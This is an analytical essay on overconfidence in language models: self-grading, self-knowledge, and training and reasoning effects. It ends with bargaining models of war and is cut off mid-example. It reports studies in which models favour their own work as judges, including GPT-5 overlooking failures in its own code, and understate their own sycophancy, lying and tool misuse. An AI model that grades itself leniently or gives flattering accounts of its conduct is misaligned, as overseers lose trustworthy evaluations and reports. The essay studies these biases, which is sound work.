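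The large gap between the models' guesses against humans and against AIs is hard to explain away, but it is not an error. In earlier experiments, people's most common guesses were between 22 and 33, and two thirds of that is between 15 and 22, so models that guessed about 20 against humans had roughly the right view of them. Their view of other AIs was less accurate. If all 28 models had played one another using their average guesses against "other AI models", the overall average would have been 8.6 and the winning target about 5.8. The 12 models that usually guessed 0 would have overestimated their rivals, the opposite of overplacement.

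### Judges of their own answers

Computer scientists often use one language model to grade the work of other models. When the model also grades its own work, comparing its grades with an answer key shows whether it ranks itself too high or too low.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) used this method with five models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles and gave its reasons. Each then judged pairs of answers, including pairs that contained its own. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and discarded any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

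DeepSeek-V3's own verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, but its true win rate was 66%. The stronger models generally overstated their win rates, while the weaker ones understated theirs and often preferred a rival's reasoning when their own answer was right. This comes close to a real measurement of placement, since the models were compared with actual rivals and the researchers know who won. If two evenly matched models each overstated their win rate by seven points, as DeepSeek-V3 did, each would report winning 57% of the time, and their self-reported win rates would add up to 114%.

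A judge's claimed win rate depends on two kinds of mistake. Let *w* be the share of contests that its answer truly wins, *a* the share of those wins that it recognizes, and *b* the share of its losses that it wrongly counts as wins. Then

claimed win rate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

With *w* = 0.66, for example, a judge that recognized 95% of its wins and claimed 30% of its losses as wins would claim a win rate of 73%. A judge that picked answers at random would claim 50% whatever its true rate, so careless judging pulls strong models' claims down and weak models' claims up. Carelessness cannot explain Mahbub and Feng's result, because they found the reverse.

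A strong judge could pick its own answers too often just by repeating its mistakes. If it misread a story when answering, it may well misread the story again when judging and then prefer its own wrong answer, even if it has no view of its own ability. Mahbub and Feng tried to separate this from a preference for answers that a judge recognizes as its own. They replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which made the judge less likely to recognize the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The replacements probably didn't make the answer worse, because they had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

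The researchers then had each judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own style. They expected the judges' preference for their own answers to shrink further once the styles matched, but it grew. The judges now favoured whichever answer they agreed with. Both recognition and agreement seem to contribute to the preference, but only recognition involves the judge treating an answer as its own.

### Why self-preference is only a proxy for placement

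Many more studies measure self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good alternatives. Their results vary widely between models and tasks, and several lack a number needed to test placement.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain what makes some types of merchant riskier than others for a payments company. The models then scored their own and one another's explanations out of 10, and the researchers compared each model's score for itself with the average score from the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored itself 0.77 points higher than the others did, Grok 4 scored itself 0.71 higher and Perplexity's Sonar 0.21 higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored themselves about 0.3 points lower. Hiding the models' names reduced these differences by about a quarter without reversing any of them.

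A model that gives itself a low score may only be a strict grader. A judge that marks every model half a point below the consensus, itself included, has not placed itself too low. Measuring placement would require subtracting each judge's average deviation on the other models' work from its deviation on its own. Strictness probably explains at least part of the result for GPT-5.1 and Claude. When 26 payments experts graded the same explanations, their scores were on average 0.46 points lower than the models', and these two models' scores were the closest to theirs.

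*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) adjusted for how lenient each judge was. Its 12 judges decided whether a piece of work met specific requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. The researchers measured how often each judge passed requirements that the work had failed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own work by its average rate for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means that the judge was equally lenient with both.

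| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in other models' code. On medical advice it was only 1.54 times as likely to do so, and Llama 4 Maverick overlooked its own failures less often than those of other models. Medical advice has no answer key, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges. On following instructions, only two of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to overlook their own failures than those of other models. GPT-5 was not one of the two, because it made too few mistakes for a reliable estimate.

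The ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because a judge that rarely excuses other models' failures can have a high ratio without excusing many of its own. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It also didn't notice the failures in its own code while writing it, so it is likely to miss them again when judging. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even after controlling for task difficulty, but that control can't account for failures that only one model tends to miss.

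A model may also prefer its own writing because that writing is familiar to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Five of the six judge models whose verdicts it plots tended to favour answers with lower perplexity, often more strongly than people did. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so this tendency could produce self-preference even if the model has no belief about who is better.

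Models sometimes favour themselves on the basis of a name alone. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each word. On its public website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with the pleasant words and "Gemini" with the unpleasant ones 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where GPT-4o often did not know which model it was, it did so 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Telling it "You are ChatGPT" raised the figure to 94%, and telling it that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%. Models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when told that they were Kingo.

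The effect was weaker when the models gave practical advice. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised one model or another, and security software and medical chatbots that ran on one or the other. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked with the model they had been told they were, though the difference was often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the effect.

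None of these ratings is an estimate of the model's own performance. GPT-4o's links between "GPT" and pleasant words are neither true nor false, so they can't be compared with its actual standing. GPT-4o could prefer everything associated with its name and still correctly predict how often it would lose to Gemini. Self-preference makes overplacement more plausible, but measuring overplacement requires asking the model for a prediction that can be checked against its actual results.

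### What models know about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured models on nine sets of tests, which cover ability as well as conduct such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and the misuse of tools. In one test of sycophancy, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They also asked the models to predict these rates for themselves and for "capable AI agents in general". The study had 12 entries: six small or medium-sized models, and three of the leading models of 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of these three tested with and without extended reasoning.

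The table shows how well different predictions tracked a model's behaviour from one situation to another. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
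| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI in general. Its answers about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Giving a model a record of its past behaviour improved its predictions, but another model given the same record predicted that behaviour better. The leading models did not do detectably better than the small ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text, but little knowledge of how they differ from other assistants.

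The regression theory assumes that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. If a model can judge only how hard a test is but still expects to beat its rivals, something other than regression must explain that expectation.

Most of this evidence concerns conduct, however, and wars depend more on ability. On the test of ability, the models largely found the same subjects hard, so each had few distinctive strengths or weaknesses to know about. Their failure to show self-knowledge there is therefore weak evidence that they lack it. A model might also know its overall level of skill without knowing which subjects it is best at, and these correlations would not detect that.

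### Better-than-average tests

Psychologists have often asked people to compare themselves with the average person on traits such as honesty or driving skill. Blandfort and Pawar similarly asked each model the same question about itself and about AI agents in general. On six sets of tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for other agents, or nine points lower when the models saw the exact questions. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for other agents.

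One model might really behave better than the average AI agent, but if "capable AI agents in general" behave like the 12 entries in the study, the differences between models' estimates for themselves and for agents in general should roughly cancel out across models. They did not, and this is some of the best evidence that models place themselves too high. The models' reports about themselves understated harmful behaviour by 19 points on average, and asking about AI agents in general removed most of that error. The gap therefore came more from models underestimating their own harmful behaviour than from overestimating that of others.

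The phrase "capable AI agents in general" does not specify which agents, though, so the models may have compared themselves with a less well-behaved group. Blandfort and Pawar also added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs to be replicated. The models' tendency to rate themselves favorably could come from training that teaches assistants to deny harmful intentions, in which case it might not extend to forecasts of winning a contest. The higher predictions on the ability test suggest that it extends at least slightly beyond questions about harmful intentions.

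*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found that most models also overstate their altruism. Andric gave 24 models 17 choices between a selfish option and a generous one, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it. The models chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. They also rated their agreement with 15 statements about their own altruism, and their average rating, converted to a percentage, was 77.5%. Eighteen of the 24 models rated their altruism at least five percentage points above their share of generous choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing the generous option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself slightly below its share of generous choices.

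Andric's study measures overestimation rather than overplacement, because no model rated anyone else's altruism. Every model could exaggerate its own generosity and still rank itself correctly among the 24. Even the overestimation is uncertain. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a 1–7 scale, rescaled to 0–100%, and there is no reason that rating should correspond to 77.5% generous choices. The prompts also asked the models to advise a friend, and someone who would give away their own $100 might not tell a friend to do the same.

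### Whether placement errors reverse on hard tasks

The direction and size of models' errors in ranking themselves depend on the model and the task, so the evidence does not show that models overplace themselves in general. GPT-5, for example, is extremely lenient with its own code but shows no clear bias on simple instructions. Some models do overplace themselves, however. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models gave themselves about a 64% chance of beating identical copies, although the true chance was known in advance to be 50%.

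Nobody seems to have tested whether models overplace themselves on easy tasks and underplace themselves on hard ones, as Moore and Healy's students did. Xu and colleagues used suitable questions at three levels of difficulty but didn't have models rank themselves against real rivals. Mahbub and Feng did use real rivals, but they compared stronger and weaker models rather than easier and harder questions.

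*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) might appear to fill the gap. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and found the most overconfidence in weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, and in rarer languages, such as COBOL and Prolog. One of its measures is called "relative confidence", but this involves asking a model which of two questions it is surer of answering. It ranks questions against each other and gives no information about how the model compares itself with other models. (The article's tables also use "overestimation" for the gap between two measures of confidence, and that gap grows with accuracy.)

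In these last two studies, the weaker models were too confident in their answers but understated their win rates, while the stronger models were better calibrated but overstated theirs. This resembles the human pattern, but the regression theory predicts the opposite errors in placement when the difference is in ability rather than in the task. In the theory's worked example, a strong student scores 7 on a quiz of average difficulty and her classmate scores 5. If her gut feeling is right, she will expect 6.6 for herself and 6.2 for the classmate. She is two points better but thinks she is only 0.4 points better, so she underplaces herself by 1.6 points. A weak student who scores 3 will overplace herself by the same amount.

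The judges in Mahbub and Feng's study could read their rivals' answers, which may be why they did not follow this prediction. A student guessing a classmate's score has much less information, as does a government guessing how well an enemy's army will fight. To test the theory, researchers would have to ask models to predict their rivals' scores without seeing their answers, on both easy and hard questions. Michael and colleagues already have the scores of eleven models on the same six sets of questions, and would need only to ask each model to estimate its own score and those of the other ten.

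## Experiments that vary training, framing and reasoning

Moore and Healy's students overestimated themselves more on harder quizzes and overplaced themselves less, which is good evidence that the two errors are distinct in people. A comparable experiment on a language model would change one thing, such as its training, and measure at least two of the three errors before and after. Researchers have changed how models are trained, who appears to have written an answer, and how long a model reasons. Nearly all measured only the model's confidence in individual answers, so they can show what makes a model express more confidence but rarely which error has grown.

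### Post-training

Language models start as base models, which only predict the next piece of text. Post-training turns them into assistants. Developers usually train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check.

The token probabilities of base models tend to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason. Text prediction training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, its average penalty is 0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3), or about 0.70. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.67.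 Training should find this simple improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Training that only rewards good answers does not include this penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence on that question. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the fine-tuned version were better calibrated than a third version that had also been trained on people's preferences.

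*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which labels each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. The experiments tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the six models' average calibration errors in percentage points. Each error covers the model's confidence in all four options, not only the one it would choose.

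| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the options | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| P(True) | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Post-training caused most of the deterioration on every measure, and the chat format added a little more. But the base models were already 39 points off when they had to state a percentage, so post-training cannot be the only cause of overconfidence in stated numbers.

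Preference training may not be the only harmful stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' random draws departed from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every stage of training, the mismatch rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training on checkable answers. This mismatch is not a measure of overprecision, because the model is not estimating anything unknown, but it matters for methods that infer confidence from repeated samples. A model whose samples bunch together will look more confident than it otherwise would.

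One study of post-training, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), did collect belief distributions. It tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 and 405 billion parameters, on 100 simulated epidemics. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down, but the models received only data from the growth period. They forecast later case numbers as five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. At the longest forecast horizon, post-training made the error score at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It had no such effect on series that grew linearly without a crash.

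These forecasts were bad for a reason other than narrow ranges. In a comparison of 28 models, the more capable ones gave higher 90th percentiles but similar 10th percentiles, so their ranges were wider but fitted the outcomes worse. Merrill and colleagues did not publish this percentile breakdown for the four Llama models in their main results. If post-training affects the Llama models in the same way, it can raise their confidence on individual items without narrowing their ranges.

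### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, an effect they call "ownership bias". They showed each model a question with each of its four options in turn as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The next table gives the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

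| Measure | Confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 | +9.8 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +17.9 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +26.1 |

Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improves calibration by up to 26 points, without any retraining. That figure is the average over six models on the most favourable measure, and individual models varied widely. On the same verbal scale, the larger Qwen3 model was 46 points more confident in "its own" answers, while the larger Llama model was only 2.5 points more confident. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, was 8 to 22 points more confident, depending on the measure. The bias also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without answer options, where average confidence rose by 8 to 20 points.

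The gain in calibration may be partly an artefact of the test. A consistent respondent's confidence in four competing options adds up to 100%. The models' confidence added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as their own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. With three of every four options wrong and confidence this high, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration, even if the model gets no better at recognizing right answers. The two versions of at least one prompt also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

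The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that confidence rises because a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to. This inference would often be sensible, but on the multiple-choice questions the researchers, not the model, had picked the answers.

The study measured confidence in individual answers, but its comparison resembles a test of placement. The model's answers and the user's were identical, so their scores were equal, and Moore and Healy's formula would count the whole difference in confidence as overplacement. But the user's message presented the answer as part of a quiz item, not as a person's attempt to solve it. In a clearer test, researchers would tell the model that a named rival had given each answer, then ask how many questions the model and the rival each got right.

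### Rewards for confident wording

Preference training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If confident wording gets a higher score, the language model will learn to use it even when its answers are no better.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They made two copies of answers already labelled "preferred" or "rejected". One copy ended with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 out of 10, and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even for rejected answers. Leng and colleagues also compared two language models before and after preference training. The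 models' stated confidence varied widely from question to question before training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

To correct the bias, the researchers retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For Llama 3 8B on maths problems, this reduced calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training. They also tried changing the reward directly:

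adjusted reward = *R* + 2 × (*R* − average reward) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *R* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 2. An answer with *R* = 3 receives an adjusted reward of 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer with *R* = 1 receives 0.2 at 90% and 1.8 at 10%.

This reward improves calibration in practice, but it doesn't encourage models to state their exact confidence. It changes linearly with *s*, so when an answer is expected to be above average, stating 100% gives the highest expected reward, however slight the advantage. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used a reward without this flaw, 2*py* − *p*², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected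 reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Training with this reward sharply reduced calibration error and the number of confident wrong answers.

Later work found the same bias in other reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested gave higher scores to unhedged wrong answers than to hedged wrong answers. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

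Training without human preferences can also produce the effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward based only on whether the final answer was right. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% and varied less between questions.

A reward for correct answers can train a model to give the same answer every time, even when that answer is uncertain. Suppose a model assigns answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it gives the answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes it towards A, and repeated samples will then all agree on an answer with a 60% chance of being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this concentration on single answers and notes that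 such a reward also encourages guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks add to the incentive to guess, because most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

All these reward studies measured a model's confidence in individual answers. Rewarding confident wording could plausibly also raise a model's estimate of its total score and narrow the ranges it gives, but none of the studies measured either effect.

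### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on the lifespan test, but more reasoning can also make calibration worse. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning, from none to 24,576. The model read 300 statements from UN climate reports and guessed whether the scientists had labelled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. Its overconfidence rose from 6% without reasoning to 21% with 384 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 45% with a small budget, fell to 36% at 768 tokens and recovered to 42% at the maximum. On expert judgments about causes of cancer, overconfidence rose from 16% to 36%.

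Strictly speaking, this experiment measured none of the three errors, because Gemini estimated how confident the scientists were in a claim and did not rate its confidence in its own estimates. It could have overrated the scientists' confidence every time and still have given its own estimates a low confidence rating if asked.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, did measure item confidence, and found the opposite. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same or similar base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, Qwen2.5-32B got 72% right with a calibration error of 13 points. A version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got 73% right with an error of only 4 points, so greater accuracy does not explain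 the improvement. (The results for Qwen3's reasoning mode are identical to those for QwQ, another reasoning model, so one set may be a copying error.)

Yoon and colleagues then edited that model's reasoning to see which parts affected its calibration. The table shows the model's calibration error, in percentage points, on two sets of factual questions.

| Reasoning the model could see | Trivia | Search-engine questions |
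|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Without its discussion of its own confidence | 6.3 | 18.7 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 10.9 | 26.2 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| None | 15.0 | 35.9 |

Removing the alternatives eliminated nearly all the benefit of reasoning, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing three examples of this kind of reasoning. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

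These results fit Moore's account of overprecision as neglect of possible errors. On that account, reasoning should reduce overconfidence when it brings up other possible answers and increase it when it only adds support for the first one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of the second case. On one factual question, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, began by expressing uncertainty, then returned repeatedly to a wrong answer, added invented details and grew more confident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with many correct solutions, perhaps because such tasks encourage a model to keep looking for alternatives.

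A model can mention an alternative outcome and still forecast that the trend will continue. Merrill and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but its forecasts followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

The choice of questions also affects the results. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that calibration error rose by 7 points in OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points in Claude between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning. This analysis included only questions that the models got wrong at every level, so it left out any that further reasoning corrected, and any rise in confidence necessarily counted as error. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence,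 especially in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not set the length of the reasoning, so harder questions probably explain this pattern.

### Whether the three errors move together

None of these studies shows one form of overconfidence changing in a language model while another stays the same. Xu and colleagues came close. They found that asking for an estimate without answers reduced overestimation, but they used only this method in their placement test, so they could not tell whether it also affected placement.

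Comparisons between studies offer weaker evidence that item confidence and the width of ranges can change independently. Longer reasoning raised o3-mini's item confidence on questions it got wrong, whereas Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort widened models' ranges without improving coverage. But the studies used different models and questions, and either difference could explain the contrast.

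Merrill and colleagues show more directly why one measure should not be used in place of another. They converted models' forecast distributions into probabilities that a quantity would pass a given threshold. The more capable models scored better on these probabilities but worse on the full distributions they came from. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so the result does not separate overestimation from overprecision. It does show that a test of yes-or-no questions can miss large errors in the probabilities a model gives to extreme outcomes.

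The evidence supports several causes of language models' high confidence in individual answers. Preference training rewards confident wording, rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on one answer, the chat format raises confidence in any answer presented as the model's own, and some reasoning leaves out alternatives. It remains unknown whether each cause also affects how a model estimates its total score, how it ranks itself against rivals, or how wide a range it gives.

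The OLMo-2 models would be well suited to testing how each stage of training affects the different kinds of overconfidence. At each stage, researchers could give the model easy and hard quizzes and ask for its expected score, a rival's expected score and a 90% range for each. If the ranges became narrower from one stage to the next while the error in the expected scores stayed the same, training would have increased overprecision without increasing overestimation.

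## What each form does in formal models of war

Most political scientists now treat war as a failure of bargaining. According to an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), they ask why states don't agree on the outcome a war would probably produce, since fighting is so costly. Bargaining models show which errors of judgment can prevent an agreement and which make no difference.

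### The condition for a settlement

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so each would rather accept any share above $30 than fight. The splits that give both states more than $30 make up the *bargaining range*. If each state is instead certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

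The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let the prize be worth 1. State A thinks it would win a war with probability *pA* and that the war would cost it *cA*, and state B has the corresponding beliefs *pB* and *cB*. A will accept a share *x* only if *x* is at least *pA* − *cA*. B will accept the remainder, 1 − *x*, only if that is at least *pB* − *cB*. Some share satisfies both of them only if their two minimums add up to no more than 1, so

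*pA* + *pB* ≤ 1 + *cA* + *cB*

Mutual optimism, in which the left side exceeds 1, therefore rules out a settlement only if the excess is greater than what A and B together expect to lose by fighting. An error that A and B share does not rule one out. If both think A has an 80% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%, B will concede more than it needs to, but the left side is exactly 1 and they can settle.

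The condition assumes the states can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks both usually hold, because states can trade money or other concessions to even out a deal, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia.

### One crisis with different errors

Suppose that A and B are equally strong and that war would cost each of them 0.15. They can settle as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.30. Neither knows that they are equal. Each starts out believing that the gap in strength follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and that the stronger side will win. Each then receives an intelligence signal equal to the true gap plus a random error, also with a variance of 1.

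A state that receives a signal of *s* in its own favour, and believes that the error has a variance of *v*, should estimate its chance of winning as

*p* = Φ(*s* / √(*v*(1 + *v*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table shows what happens when both states receive the same signal and make the same error.

| Judgment | Signal in own favour | Each side's estimate | Sum | Can they settle? |
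|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Overprecise (*v* = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.63 | No |
| Accurate | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Overprecise (*v* = 0.25) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Overplaced by 0.3 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.33 | No |
| Overprecise (*v* = 0.25) | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | Yes |

When both signals are mildly favourable, accurate states can settle, but only if A gets between 49% and 51% of the prize. Overprecise states cannot settle, because each treats weak evidence as strong. Overprecision has no effect when the signals are neutral, but overplacement still does. Each state in the fifth row weighs its evidence correctly and then adds 0.3 to the gap in its own favour, which is just enough to prevent a deal.

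Adding 0.3 to both armies' strength would have no effect, because the gap between them would stay the same.

The last row shows mutual pessimism. Both states received discouraging signals and took them too seriously, so each would accept as little as 4% of the prize to avoid a war. They could settle on almost any division.

These signals were chosen to make the differences clear. The next table shows how often each result would occur if A and B were equally strong and their signals varied at random.

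| Judgment | Estimates add up to more than 1.30 | Estimates add up to less than 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 19% | 19% |
| Overprecise | 29% | 29% |
| Overplaced by 0.3 | 49% | 4% |

Even accurate states would find no acceptable division in about a fifth of these crises, because their signals sometimes mislead them both. Overprecision makes mutual optimism and mutual pessimism more common by the same amount. Overplacement makes mutual optimism more common and nearly eliminates mutual pessimism. Extreme overprecision is slightly less dangerous than the moderate overprecision in the table. If each state were completely certain after any signal, however weak, both would be certain of victory a quarter of the time.

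### Expecting a cheap war

Overestimation can also prevent a settlement by making war look less costly than it is. Besides the odds of winning, a government's expectations about a war include its cost and duration, the behaviour of allies and the economy's ability to sustain the effort (Slantchev and Tarar 2011, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*).

The estimates of the accurate states with favourable signals add up to 1.28. If each state also overestimates how fast its army can advance, and so expects to lose only 0.10 instead of 0.15, the threshold falls from 1.30 to 1.20. They can then no longer settle, even though neither has misjudged its rival or its chance of winning.

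Expecting war to have low costs can remove the margin that would have absorbed a disagreement about the odds, but it cannot eliminate the bargaining range without such a disagreement. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, point out that if states are uncertain only about costs, some agreement always exists that both prefer to war. Their estimated probabilities of victory then add up to 1, and the threshold stays above 1 as long as each side expects war to cost it something.

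States can still fail to find a deal that exists. In one of Fearon's models, A seizes some territory and B must either accept the loss or fight. The two agree on who would win, but A does not know how willing B is to bear the losses of a war. A larger seizure gains A more if B accepts it but is also more likely to make B fight, so A's best choice often carries some risk of war. Fearon uses this result to argue against Blainey's claim that states fight only when they disagree about their relative strength.

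### What a rival's willingness to fight should reveal

Fearon considers three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win. Their leaders may be emotionally committed to a belief, such as that their own soldiers are braver. They may reach different conclusions because war is too complicated to analyse fully. Or each government may have private information, such as secret plans or knowledge of how well its troops are trained. Only private information is compatible with full rationality, on the standard view that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate.

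But private information alone cannot explain a war between rational states, because they could gain by sharing it. If A and B compared their favourable signals of 0.5, they would see that the two cancel out. Both would then put their chances at 50%, and the sum would fall from 1.28 to 1.

Fearon argues that states do not share what they know because each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak state can win concessions by pretending to be strong, so its rival will discount claims of strength. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings that it would fight had little effect on German leaders. A strong state may prefer to hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50%. Japan had much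 better intelligence about both armies, but a state that reveals its plans and capabilities may lose the advantage they give it.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational states do not need to share their information, because a rival's willingness to fight already reveals some of it. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays anything.

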